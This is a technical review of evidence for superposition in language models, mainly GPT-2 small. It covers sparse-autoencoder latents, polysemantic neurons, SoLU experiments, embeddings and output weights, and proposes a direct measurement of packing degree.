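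At layer 10, the standard SAE had a group of 593 latents with no common theme, whose directions all pointed partly away from the first principal component. The SAE trained on the output and later activations had only two latents in that region. This component takes extreme values at the first position in a text. To see whether it matters at later positions, the researchers replaced its values there with values from other texts. The output barely changed, with a divergence of 0.01, less than for any other component in the top 30.

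The 593 latents, a group about three-quarters as large as the layer's width, had therefore formed around a quantity that hardly affects the output. They also have components in other directions, so the experiment does not show that removing them would be harmless. Training on the output does not always produce fewer latents for the same thing. In one region at layer 6, where most latents respond to the marker between documents, the SAE trained on the output and later activations had 48 latents, while the standard SAE had two.

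### Edits through silent latents and unused pathways

A dictionary direction can match a feature even when its latent never activates for that feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) showed this with a toy model that represented 22 features in eight dimensions. For every feature, a TopK SAE with 128 latents had a dictionary direction whose cosine similarity to the feature was at least 0.9, ignoring sign. For two features, the matching latent did not activate on any of the 500 inputs that contained only that feature, although the cosines were 0.9997 and 0.9998.

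In both cases, two features had opposite directions. The latent pointed along one feature and activated for it, but could not activate for the other because a latent's value cannot be negative. Removing the latent had no effect on the second feature. When Bal set the latent to a negative value, the second feature's output rose about 200 to 300 times as much as the other outputs did on average. Editing along a latent's direction can therefore change a feature's output even if the latent never activates for that feature.

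The matching ignores sign, so it may have missed another latent that does activate for the second feature. The result shows a problem with matching by cosine, but not necessarily a gap in the SAE. Bal reports that up to 77% of matched features have silent latents, but this headline figure comes from an earlier run with a poor SAE and includes matches below the 0.9 threshold. In a repeat of the experiment, three of that SAE's 18 matches above the threshold had silent latents.

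Bal then audited Bloom's SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small with 83 concepts, including beekeeping and glassblowing. Bal estimated each concept's direction as the difference between the average activations on eight sentences with the concept and eight without it. Only seven concepts had a latent with a cosine of at least 0.5 to their direction, and one of those seven latents never activated on its concept. Removing a matched latent typically changed the model's predictions for that concept's words 1.6 times as much as its predictions for other concepts' words. With seven cases, the 95% interval for this ratio ran from 0.05 to 5.3, so the edits may not have been specific at all.

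One latent was the closest match for eight unrelated concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Bal leaves open whether the latent combines these concepts or the estimated directions share an error. A shared error is plausible, because sixteen sentences give only a rough estimate of a direction in 768 dimensions, and an earlier set of concepts with more formulaic sentences produced more of these shared matches. The audit is therefore weak evidence about how many of GPT-2's features the SAE has found.

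*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains that an edit can also change the output through a pathway the model does not normally use. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for Mary and −1 for John, but no later layer reads it. The second affects the output but is normally always 0. Copying Mary's value along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) into John's activation, (−1, 0), gives (0, 1). The output changes because the second coordinate is now 1. Copying Mary's entire activation, (1, 0), would not change the output.

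*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case from the name-completion task in which an edit along one direction in an MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while replacing the layer's whole activation increased it by 8%. Wu and colleagues have replied that such effects can still be meaningful. Makelov and colleagues' control test guards against the problem, because an edit succeeds only if the resulting prediction matches the one from a real activation.

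### Why successful edits do not give a count

Even when an edit works through the model's normal computation, it shows only that a particular direction matters, not that GPT-2 small represents separate features along more directions than its 768 dimensions. Some of the most precise edits to the model use no more directions than there are dimensions.

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, tried to change which country the model assigns to a city without changing the continent, and to change the continent without changing the country. They used 40 cities and scored each method by its average accuracy on the country and continent questions. Distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the 768 axes from examples of the desired edits and so uses only perpendicular directions, scored about 95%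 in the early layers. Editing individual dimensions of the residual stream scored about 70%. Of four public SAEs, one matched that 70% and three, including two from Braun and colleagues, scored lower.

The comparison favors the rotation, because the researchers trained it for this task, while the SAEs were general-purpose. Some of the SAEs' errors also came from poor reconstruction. At layer 1, Bloom's SAE preserved only about half of the model's knowledge of the cities, even before any edit. The SAEs' low scores therefore do not refute superposition, though the rotation's success shows that two attributes can be controlled cleanly without overlapping directions.

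The problem remains even if many edits succeed. For small edits, the change in the model's output is approximately Jw, where w is the edit and J is the matrix of the output's derivatives with respect to the activation. Every w is a linear combination of 768 basis vectors, so the effects of 768 independent edits determine the effects of all the others. Even if small edits with all 24,576 latents of one of Bloom's SAEs succeeded, they would have at most 768 independent effects.

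Larger edits can trigger nonlinear responses, so they could distinguish more features, but a successful edit alone doesn't show that they do. In the layer with ten colors and ten shapes, replacing the blue-square latent with the red-circle latent would work perfectly, as would a swap between any other two of the 100 combinations, even though the layer has only 20 features.

Because dictionary directions overlap, an edit along one also changes the readings along others. For two directions of length one, moving the activation by δ along the first changes the reading along the second by δ times the cosine between them. For 24,576 directions in 768 dimensions, the Welch calculation implies that the squared changes in all the other readings sum, on average, to at least 31 times the squared change in the intended reading. Each unintended change is typically small, and a threshold could remove many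 of them. Clean edits are therefore compatible with superposition, but an edit may also change other features.

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, prove an upper bound on how far the output after an edit can differ from that of a perfectly isolated edit. They assume linear readouts, and the part of the bound due to the edit grows with the average squared cosine between directions. They also trained an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with a penalty on overlap, then fine-tuned the language model around it. In one math problem, they replaced a latent for the name "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua". The model wrote about "Aquaman" and still reached the correct answer, 624. They report that the penalty made edits more isolated without reducing accuracy. Because they changed the language model, these results don't show how much the original model's features overlap.

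Testing edits separately is not enough for a causal count of features. Suppose three directions lie in a plane, each 120 degrees from the next. An edit along any one of them moves the activation, so all three edits can succeed separately. But the directions add up to zero, so applying all three edits with equal strength leaves the activation unchanged. In 768 dimensions, 24,576 directions have at least 23,808 independent combinations of edits that cancel in this way. If features are sparse, the model may never need to set that many at once, so a causal count would have to test small sets of features together and check that each one responds as intended while the rest stay the same.

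## Evidence from neurons, embeddings and output weights

Some evidence for superposition comes from MLP neurons and from the vectors that represent tokens at a model's input and output. This evidence does not involve SAEs, so dictionary size and feature splitting cannot distort it.

### Polysemantic neurons

The superposition hypothesis began as an explanation for polysemantic neurons, and neurons with a single clear meaning seem to be rare. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to use GPT-4 to describe the 307,000 neurons of a large GPT-2 model. The descriptions captured more than half of the variance in activity for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. The post also cites a 2020 study in which Geva and colleagues found an average of 3.6 recognizable patterns per neuron in a small language model.

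But polysemantic neurons can also appear in layers without superposition. This happens when the feature directions don't line up with individual neurons, and ordinary next-token training can also cause it. In Bricken and colleagues' example of one neuron and four features, the loss was lower when the neuron responded to two features than when it responded to one. This is not superposition, because no readout can tell the two features apart.

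The advantage of responding to two features rather than one depends on the loss function. If training instead minimized the squared error of the predicted probabilities, with a target of 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others, the two solutions would have the same average error. A neuron that responds to one feature would have no error on that feature and an error of ⅔ on each of the other three, for an average of ½. A neuron that responds to two features would have an error of ½ on every input. Toy models trained on squared error may therefore understate how often neurons in language models become polysemantic for reasons other than superposition.

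Two features can also end up on the same neuron by accident. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues studied small autoencoders with enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Random starting weights sometimes favored the same neuron for two features, and training then strengthened the overlap. For example, if 100 features each started on one of 1,000 neurons at random, about five pairs would share a neuron, although at least 900 neurons would be free. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a forum version of the work, describes a winner-take-all process driven partly by a penalty on activity. The paper found that noise in the neurons can have a similar effect.

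In this setup, unrelated features never occur together, so sharing a neuron does little harm. A commenter predicted that the effect would shrink considerably, perhaps to nothing, if features could occur together. Lecomte replied that most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that this needed testing.

Sometimes a computation itself requires mixed neurons. A network can multiply two numbers x and y by using

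xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)²

Neurons that help compute these squares respond to both x and y, even though the network handles only two quantities. Other neurons may look polysemantic because one word has several meanings. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and about finance might be detecting the word itself. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that, in models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, much of the neuron overlap researchers had attributed to superposition comes from such shared word forms.

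The post on neuron polysemanticity still states that superposition probably causes a substantial fraction of it, and does not demonstrate the alternatives in a real model. Even so, a polysemantic neuron is weak evidence of superposition, because many other processes would produce one. It also does not show how many features the layer has.

### Compound words in Pythia

Groups of neurons can be more informative than single ones. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) looked for over 100 known properties in the MLP neurons of seven Pythia models, using linear classifiers restricted to a few neurons, called sparse probes.

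The researchers' main test of superposition used compound words. A phrase such as "social security" consists of two tokens, which the model has to combine to get the meaning. There are far too many common phrases for each to have its own neuron. For each of 21 phrases, the researchers collected 2,000 short passages ending with the phrase and 8,000 ending with only one of its words in the same position, such as "social" followed by a different token.

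Many individual neurons separated these two groups almost perfectly, but on ordinary text the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in Pythia-70M responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest examples were German words starting with "Schönhe", so a researcher who read only those examples would have missed the English phrases.

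The researchers then found three neurons in one layer that all responded to "social security". Each also responded to other text, sometimes more strongly, but their summed activity separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other token combination observed. The researchers reported similar examples for all 21 phrases in early layers of Pythia 1B.

Such sums can represent more phrases than there are neurons. For example, nine neurons can form a three-by-three grid in which each phrase activates one group of three. The three rows, three columns and six diagonals (which wrap around the edges) make 12 groups, and no two groups share more than one neuron. When one phrase is present, its group has a total activity of 3 and every other group has at most 1. Subtracting 2 from each total and applying a ReLU gives 1 for the phrase that is present and 0 for the other 11. The nine neurons therefore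 represent 12 features, and each neuron responds to four phrases. With groups of three that share at most one neuron, the 3,072 neurons in one layer of GPT-2 small could represent about 1.57 million phrases.

This works so well because only one two-word phrase can end at any given token. Gurnee and colleagues describe an even more extreme case, in which any number of mutually exclusive features fit into two dimensions. The n feature directions have length α and point at equal angles around a circle. The readout of feature i is ReLU(wᵢ·h + b), where h is the activation vector. It should be 1 for the active feature and 0 for its nearest neighbors, which requires

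α² + b = 1

α² cos(2π/n) + b = 0

As the number of features rises from five to 100, α² grows from about 1.4 to about 507 and b falls from about −0.4 to about −506. Packing more features into the plane therefore takes larger weights and more negative constants. The researchers found this combination mainly in the first quarter of Pythia's MLP layers, where they expected the model to assemble tokens into phrases. They caution that other causes could produce the same pattern. The construction has a separate output neuron for every feature, so it models storage in a narrow residual stream rather than features sharing neurons.

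Rotation could still explain the compound-word results. To test this, the researchers multiplied the activations by random matrices and compared the best 50 individual coordinates before and after. The original neurons predicted the phrases better. Training has therefore at least partly aligned the phrases with neurons, because under an arbitrary rotation the neurons would have predicted them no better than other directions.

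The study identified 21 phrases, while each layer of Pythia 1B has 8,192 neurons, so it does not show that a layer has more features than neurons. Gurnee and colleagues write that conclusive proof of superposition would require identifying more features than neurons. They consider it evident that this many features exist, because text contains so many meaningful phrases, facts and names. GPT-3, for instance, has probably learned about more people than it has neurons (roughly five million). This makes superposition likely, but a model could represent many people as combinations of a smaller set of features, and those features could be spread across layers, so the number of people does not establish how many features any one layer has.

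The probe results are similarly ambiguous. If several neurons predict a property better than one neuron does, the property may be in superposition, or it may be a combination of simpler properties. The researchers found separate neurons for several sports, so a probe for "athlete" could succeed by adding up their activations.

They also removed individual neurons that seemed to respond to a single context, such as French text, but did not test the compound words this way. Setting one French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in Pythia-70M but by only 0.2% in Pythia-6.9B. Other text was nearly unaffected. So some important features may have their own neurons, even if other features share neurons. Removing single neurons linked to facts about people, such as their occupation, had very little effect, perhaps because other neurons carried the same information.

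### Suppressing features that share neurons

If a model relies on superposition, making superposition harder should make the model worse. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, ran an experiment of this kind while trying to make neurons easier to interpret. They replaced the activation function in the MLP layers with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax turns the layer's inputs into positive weights that add up to 1, and SoLU multiplies each input by its weight. In a layer of eight neurons, if one has an input of 4 and the others 0, SoLU shrinks the 4 only to about 3.5. If four have an input of 1 and the others 0, it shrinks each 1 to about 0.18. SoLU therefore preserves strong features that have their own neuron and suppresses features spread over several neurons.

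Neurons became easier to interpret, but the models performed like standard models 30% to 50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm, which subtracts the average from a list of numbers and divides by the standard deviation, removed this loss in performance. With the LayerNorm, models of up to about 50 billion parameters performed like standard models between 5% smaller and 5% larger.

LayerNorm can restore the features that SoLU suppresses. In the example with eight neurons, the spread-out pattern was about a tenth as long as the concentrated one after SoLU, and LayerNorm makes the two equally long. It turns the spread-out pattern's four values of 0.18 into 1 and its four zeros into −1, and it reduces the strong single neuron from 3.5 to about 2.6. The researchers concluded that performance had recovered because the model could use superposition again, and they called this the "first real (albeit circumstantial)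 evidence" for superposition over its alternatives.

One of the researchers also examined a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", and sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description. Weak activations were much more often unrelated to the two words after LayerNorm than before it. This would be expected if LayerNorm let hidden features through, but the check covered only one neuron, and the researcher knew whether each example came from before or after LayerNorm.

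LayerNorm may instead have led to the recovery by correcting the scale of the activations and making training easier, which is why the team originally added it. A model that corrected the scale while still suppressing spread-out features would distinguish between the two explanations, but the paper does not describe one.

SoLU also has effects besides discouraging superposition. It would suppress a few perpendicular features that didn't line up with neurons, although training could avoid this by aligning them. It also weakens features that have their own neurons when several are active at once. For example, if two neurons have inputs of 4 and two have inputs of 1, their outputs are about 1.9 and 0.02, respectively. A layer in which many features must be active at once could therefore perform worse even if every feature had its own neuron.

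The interpretability results are also less clear than they first seemed. In models with up to 40 layers, raters who did not know which model a neuron came from found a plausible description for about 60% of neurons with SoLU and LayerNorm, compared with 35% in standard models. At 64 layers, the figures were 42% and 33%. A 16-layer model with the LayerNorm but without SoLU scored about halfway between the standard model and the one with both, so SoLU did not cause the whole improvement. The raters saw only examples that strongly activated each neuron. The researchers later became more pessimistic about this measure because a neuron can have a clear meaning when strongly active but respond to a mixture of things when less active.

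The experiment is still better evidence than a polysemantic neuron, because the superposition hypothesis predicts both the loss of performance and the recovery. But neither result shows how many features the model has. In January 2024, an update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread still treated whether evidence could be found for a "strong superposition hypothesis" as an open question.

### Word senses in embeddings

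The idea of superposition in language representations is older than the transformer. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, studied word2vec and GloVe, two methods that give each word one fixed vector. They proposed that the vector for an ambiguous word is a weighted sum of the vectors its senses would have if they were separate words:

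v(tie) ≈ α₁v(clothing) + α₂v(drawn match) + α₃v(fasten)

Under their model of how text arises, each sense's weight is the share of the word's occurrences with that sense. If "tie" meant clothing three times as often as a drawn match and had no other senses, the weights would be 0.75 and 0.25.

Real texts do not label word senses, so the researchers created ambiguous words by replacing two unrelated words with a single new one throughout Wikipedia. They then compared the new word's vector with the vector predicted from the two original words' vectors. For GloVe, the average cosine similarity was 0.91 with 1,000 pairs and 0.77 with 30,000.

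To find the senses of real words, the researchers used sparse coding, which rebuilds each word vector from a few directions in a shared set. They chose the size of the set, as researchers do with an SAE, and about 2,000 directions gave recognizable topics, such as clothing or sports matches.

"Superposition" also has a weaker meaning in this work, where it refers to a sum of vectors that could be perpendicular and fewer than the embedding's dimensions. A word's sum is the same each time the word occurs, so the embedding alone doesn't indicate whether a particular "tie" is clothing or a drawn match. The result makes it more plausible that transformer embeddings combine meanings linearly, and it fits Deng and colleagues' later breakdown of GPT-2's embedding for "season". But it doesn't establish that GPT-2 stores more recoverable features than dimensions.

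### Tokens at the input

The vocabulary is a complete list of tokens, fixed in advance, whereas most features have no such list. GPT-2 small has 50,257 tokens, about 65 per dimension, and the example of random token vectors showed that they can meet both conditions for superposition at the input.

However, this kind of superposition is easy to achieve, because only one token occurs at each position. Sixteen on/off signals have 65,536 combinations, enough to give each of the 50,257 tokens its own code. Storing even a few hundred independent features is a much larger task, because any combination of them could be present. With 768 such features, there would be 2⁷⁶⁸ combinations to distinguish.

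Gurnee and colleagues' circle illustrates the same point. In exact arithmetic, two dimensions would be enough to represent GPT-2's whole vocabulary, with directions about 11,300 units long and a constant of about −128 million. The packing degree would be over 25,000, even though the layer would hold only one token at a time. GPT-2 also adds a position vector to the token's embedding, but that makes only two active vectors.

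The token count shows that having more features than dimensions is possible in GPT-2, and even unremarkable, when the features are mutually exclusive. The stronger claim is about properties that can occur together, such as French text, a sarcastic tone and the subject of cooking.

### Overlap in the output weights

A language model scores each token by taking the inner product of the final activation vector with that token's row in the output weight matrix. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. In GPT-2, the rows of this matrix are also the input embeddings.

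In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) examined the output matrices of GPT-2, OPT, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models, in which each row represents a token. They treated each token as a feature. Every row was nonzero, and there were many more tokens than dimensions. From this they concluded that the models use strong superposition, in which every feature has a direction and the directions overlap.

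With so many more rows than dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable. Liu and colleagues also report that the average squared cosine between rows roughly follows 1/m, where m is the width, though their data were noisy and they did not fit a line. Random directions would give the same relationship. For GPT-2 small, 1/m is 0.00130, and the lowest possible average for that many vectors is 0.00128.

Row length is also an uncertain sign that a model represents a token. In Liu and colleagues' toy model, a row of length zero means that the network does not represent a feature. In GPT-2, such a row would give its token a score of zero in every context, which might be too high for a rare token. Training may therefore lengthen the row to let the model lower the score. Liu and colleagues also suggest that next-token training favors nonzero rows for unimportant tokens.

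Their more distinctive evidence concerns how a model's loss falls as its width grows. They modified the toy model of Elhage and colleagues so that some features were more frequent than others, and used weight decay to control superposition:

- **Weak superposition:** Only the most frequent features have directions, and the loss comes mostly from the features left out. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^a, with a above 1, the loss falls roughly as 1/m^(a−1).
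- **Strong superposition:** All features have directions, and the loss comes from their overlap. Squared overlaps fall as 1/m, and so does the loss, unless the frequencies are very unequal.

Token frequencies in real text had an exponent a close to 1. With weak superposition, the loss should then fall very slowly as models get wider, whereas strong superposition predicts an exponent of about 1. To compare these predictions with real models, Liu and colleagues fitted

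loss = C/m^q + constant

The fit used the same C and q for all models, but a separate constant for each combination of model family and test dataset. The fitted q was 0.91 ± 0.04, which means that doubling the width removes about 47% of the width-dependent part of the loss, compared with 50% for an exponent of 1. The fitted exponent differs from 1 by a little more than twice the stated uncertainty, but it is much closer to the prediction for strong superposition than to the prediction for weak superposition.

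This supports their account, but wider models also differ in other ways. In the models they studied, the number of parameters grew roughly as m^2.5, so models twice as wide had nearly six times as many parameters. The toy model has no transformer layers, and Liu and colleagues expect those layers to contribute to the loss too. They argue that this contribution should shrink at a similar rate in models with a near-optimal balance of width and depth, but they did not measure it separately. Other theories also predict that loss follows a power law. An exponent near 1 is therefore indirect evidence that overlap is the cause.

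It is also unclear what counts as a feature at the output. If the features are the token scores, a linear readout recovers all 50,257 exactly, because the model computes them with one. But the scores are linear combinations of the same 768 numbers, so they cannot all vary independently. If each feature is "the next token is X", only one can be true at a time, as at the input.

### From the vocabulary to middle layers

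None of these results applies directly to the middle layers of GPT-2, which most of the SAE studies examined. The output rows show which directions affect the final scores, but not which properties an earlier layer represents or whether its features have directions like those of the tokens. Middle layers may also discard some details of the current token while processing the meaning of the passage.

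Interference is a bigger problem there too, because many properties can be present at once. A layer that easily distinguishes 50,257 tokens one at a time might therefore fail to separate even a few thousand features when dozens are active.

The size of GPT-2's vocabulary does not show how many features a middle layer represents, because the model would have 50,257 tokens whether its middle layers represented 500 features or 50,000.

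## The measurement that is missing

SAEs, neurons and token vectors give only indirect evidence about superposition in GPT-2's middle layers. A direct measurement would take properties that the model represents at one layer and count how many a single readout can recover from that layer's 768 numbers. Nobody has reported such a count for GPT-2 small.

### Packing degree

Shi and colleagues define the packing degree as the size of the largest set of overlapping features that one readout recovers to the required accuracy, divided by the width. If no such set exists, the packing degree is zero.

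The result depends heavily on the class of readouts. For the two rare features that share one dimension, the packing degree is 2 with a ReLU readout, but 0 with linear readouts at any tolerance below one half.

A model with more recoverable features than dimensions usually has a packing degree above 1, but not always. If 767 features had perpendicular directions and two more shared the last dimension, a readout might recover all 769, but only those two would overlap, so the packing degree would be 2/768. This exception hardly matters in practice because directions in a trained network are almost never exactly perpendicular, so the difficulty lies in meeting the recovery condition.

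In their September 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues assessed fifty open questions that other researchers had posed in 2022 and 2025. They class the question of whether superposition describes trained models as still open, because they found no trained network for which a packing degree had been given with a stated feature list, tolerance and readout class.

Later work has not made this measurement. In October 2026, Peng and colleagues reported that pairs of SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their latents, compared with at most 15% for PCA directions. This overlap suggests that the activations contain recurring sparse directions, but a few hundred perpendicular features could produce the same overlap without superposition. The paper's theory assumes that features outnumber dimensions.

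### The list of features

A test for GPT-2 small could use the residual stream at layer 8, where Leask and colleagues trained their SAEs. The test needs at least 769 features whose values come from the text, for example from human labels or from programs that detect a language or a grammatical role. Taking the values from SAE latents would make the test circular.

Good labels don't guarantee that the model represents a property. Shi and colleagues point out that linear probes scored below 0.95 on 6 of 15 strategy concepts in the chess model that Karvonen and colleagues studied. The SAEs also did worst on those concepts. A list of properties for GPT-2 would also include some that the model doesn't represent, so researchers would have to start with far more than 769 candidates.

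The list must also not consist of combinations of a few variables, such as the 780 pairs that 40 features can form. Researchers could detect such combinations by searching the labels for rules that separate features would sometimes break. For example, if "1 and 2" and "1 and 3" are both true, then "2 and 3" must be true as well. Features that never occur together, such as token identities, are also unsuitable because they are too easy to pack.

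For uncorrelated features, the average R² of linear readouts can't exceed the width divided by the number of features. With a width of 768, at most 853 uncorrelated features can each reach an R² of 0.9 (768/0.9 ≈ 853). If linear readouts recovered 2,000 features that accurately, the features would have to be correlated.

The same limit shows that 769 is too low a target. A linear readout could recover 769 uncorrelated features from 768 dimensions with an average R² of 0.9987, so sharing dimensions would barely reduce the readout's accuracy. A convincing result would need several thousand features that are at most weakly correlated.

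### The readout and the text

Researchers have to choose which kinds of readout to allow before the test, because a readout that is too powerful can compute a feature that the model itself hasn't computed. Suppose the activation vector still identifies the current token as "Paris". A large network trained on such vectors could learn that Paris is a capital city, even if GPT-2 doesn't represent that fact at this layer. A linear map with an added constant, followed by a ReLU, is a more sensible choice, since the model's next MLP layer can do something similar.

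Even a linear probe can fit noise. With 768 weights and a constant, it can usually match any values on 769 tokens exactly. It can also separate half of all possible yes/no labelings of 1,538 randomly placed points. The test therefore has to score readouts on text they were not trained on. New text is not always enough, because a probe can memorize which words have a property. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard check, a control task that gives each word a random label. If a probe learns the random labels just as well, its accuracy on the real labels is little evidence about the property.

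The accuracy measure has to suit rare features. For a feature present on one token in a thousand, a readout that always outputs "no" is right 99.9% of the time, but its R² is at most zero. Separating the "yes" cases from the "no" cases is also too weak a standard if the gap between them can be tiny. Hänni and colleagues prove that two features can each be separable in this sense even though no MLP layer can make "both are present" separable. The model might therefore be unable to compute with features that a probe detects. A threshold on R² or on the largest error avoids this problem if researchers set it before they see the results.

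Finally, one readout must recover all the features on the same ordinary text. Researchers often test a probe on a dataset built so that half the examples have the property. A probe with a false-positive rate of 1% can look excellent on such a dataset, but in ordinary text, where the property occurs on one token in a thousand, about ten out of eleven of its detections would be wrong. Testing each feature on a separate dataset can also hide interference, because the other features on the list may rarely occur in it. Joint testing takes a lot of text, because a feature that occurs on one token in 10,000 appears only about 1,000 times in 10 million tokens.

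### Readable properties in random networks

A layer might pass this test without representing the listed properties in any useful sense. Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough MLP layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of its inputs (1 if both are active, 0 otherwise) linearly readable, as long as only a few inputs are active at once.

Their readout for inputs 1 and 2 divides the neurons into two groups. In one group, the neuron's weights for the two inputs have the same sign, and in the other group they have opposite signs. The readout subtracts the average activation of the opposite-sign group from that of the same-sign group. If the weights follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and no other input is active, the averages are:

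| Active inputs | Same-sign neurons | Opposite-sign neurons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only one | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

Dividing the difference by 0.47 gives 1 when both inputs are active and 0 otherwise. The random weights add an error that shrinks as the number of neurons grows. With at most two active inputs and 3,072 neurons, as in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small, the typical error is about 0.06.

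A thousand inputs have 499,500 pairs. A threshold of 0.5 would usually classify all of them correctly, so an untrained layer would have about 163 readable properties per neuron. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this effect could explain why another researcher could read arbitrary XORs of concepts from language models, where an XOR is true when exactly one of two statements is true. They conclude that a successful probe may be weak evidence that a model uses a concept, and they are cautious about how many of the units found by SAEs are used by the model.

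Researchers should therefore run the same test on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which would also help show whether simple cues explain the results. In the chess study, probes on a random model scored 0.89 for castling rights, which correlate with the move number. But even a large difference between the trained and random models would not show that later layers use the properties. Showing that would require an intervention.

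### Failed readouts

If the test recovered only 500 features, the packing degree could still be above 1. The list might omit features that the model represents, or include properties that the model doesn't represent. The readout might also be too weak, as a linear probe is for two features that share a dimension, or the training of the readout might have failed.

Shi and colleagues point out that showing a packing degree of at most 1 would require an upper limit on what any readout in the class can do. Even then, the result would apply only to the features on the list. Superposition is therefore easier to confirm than to rule out, because one valid list and one successful readout are enough to confirm it.

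Synthetic data could help explain a failure to recover many features from GPT-2. Shi and colleagues describe a benchmark with 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 small. If a training method recovered thousands of features from the benchmark but only a few hundred from GPT-2, weak training would be a less likely explanation for the difference. The comparison would still depend on how closely the synthetic data resembled GPT-2's activations.

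### Measures of geometry

Several recent studies measure how feature directions overlap. In *Spectral Superposition* (2026), Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues use the frame operator, which is the sum of the matrices wwᵀ over all feature directions w. Its eigenvectors show which parts of the space the features occupy, and the operator stays the same if the features are renumbered.

Their example has five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" point in three directions, 120 degrees apart, in one plane. "Heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along the remaining axis. The frame operator has an eigenvalue of 1.5 in the plane and 2 along the axis, so its eigenspaces separate the two groups of features. Ivanov and colleagues prove that in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, when features use all the available capacity, each feature lies in a single eigenspace.

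This method describes how features are arranged but cannot determine how many there are. For example, three directions of length one, 120 degrees apart, give a frame operator of 1.5 times the identity matrix, and so do two perpendicular directions with a squared length of 1.5. The method also needs the feature directions as input, and nobody knows them for GPT-2. Applying it to an SAE's dictionary would describe the dictionary's directions, which may not match GPT-2's features.

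Overlap matters only if the features occur together. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) therefore multiply three quantities for each pair of latents: the cosine between their directions, the share of inputs on which both are active, and the average product of their values on those inputs. A pair that is never active together scores zero. If the average products are equal, a pair with a cosine of 0.3 that is active together on 1% of inputs scores the same as a pair with a cosine of 0.03 that is active together on 10%.

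Among SAEs for Pythia-160M, those with a more restricted encoder had less overlap by this measure between latents that were active together, though not across the whole dictionary. This is useful evidence about SAEs, but the measure describes how latents combine in a reconstruction. It doesn't compare the reading of a feature with a value known from another source, so it cannot show that one of the model's features causes an error in reading another.

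### Testing for interference

If the model uses superposition, such errors should be predictable from the features' directions and values. Suppose a readout measures feature 1 along direction v, and feature 2 has direction w and value f. Feature 2 should then change the reading of feature 1 by (v·w)f. If v·w is 0.1, feature 2 should add 0.1 to the reading when f is 1 and 0.2 when f is 2. If a third feature is also present and its direction has a dot product of −0.1 with v, it should cancel part of the error.

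Researchers would have to estimate w from texts where the features occur separately, then predict the readings for texts where they occur together. Using the same texts for both steps would make the prediction largely repeat the fit. The sign and size of each error matter because features might be harder to read in complicated texts for other reasons. If the feature directions were random and each active feature had strength 1, the typical error in 768 dimensions would also grow from 0.11 with ten other active features to 0.23 with 40.

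A better linear readout can remove such interference when no feature's direction is a combination of the others, as with the two features at 60 degrees. The errors that remain under the best linear readout are therefore the most informative.

Interference should also affect the connections between features in different layers. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied this in a ReLU toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions. The model has to reproduce its input, so only the 100 connections that link a feature to itself are useful. The other 9,900 exist because the features' directions overlap. The researchers counted a connection as real if setting it to zero clearly raised the loss.

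Olah and colleagues trained two toy models from different random starting points. The real connections were positive in both models, but the interference connections in one were unrelated to those in the other. Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in the connections between latents and output tokens in two one-layer language models. Olah and colleagues take the resemblance as a sign that real models have interference connections too, but they ask readers to treat all their claims with low confidence. Imprecise latents or incomplete training might produce the same pattern.

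Measuring interference weights in GPT-2 would take a lot of computation, because two of Bloom's SAEs have about 604 million possible connections between them and the test requires a separate loss measurement for each. In a second toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, real and interference connections also overlapped in size, so researchers can't simply discard the small ones. Olah and colleagues expect the exact test to be practical for a small number of connections. In GPT-2, these could link features from an independent list, so the test wouldn't rely on SAE latents.

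### Counting separable effects

It is still unknown whether the model uses more than 768 features separately. Shi and colleagues note that a causal count needs a list of distinct features, a set of allowed edits, a minimum effect size and a list of behaviors that should stay the same. It also needs a rule against counting the same direction twice at different strengths.

Because small edits have at most 768 independent effects, the edits must be large enough to trigger nonlinear responses. GPT-2 small may respond this way. A 2023 study by Heimersheim and Mendel found plateaus around the model's activation vectors, within which small changes barely affect the output. Hänni and colleagues call this weak evidence that the model corrects small errors, as a network that computes with overlapping features would need to do.

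Testing features in small sets would also reveal compounds. In the layer with ten colors and ten shapes, where every swap works on its own, adding "blue square" and "red circle" produces the same activation as adding "blue circle" and "red square". A model with 100 separate features could give the two pairs different activations. A list of 769 features has 295,296 pairs and about 75 million groups of three, so researchers would have to test a sample.

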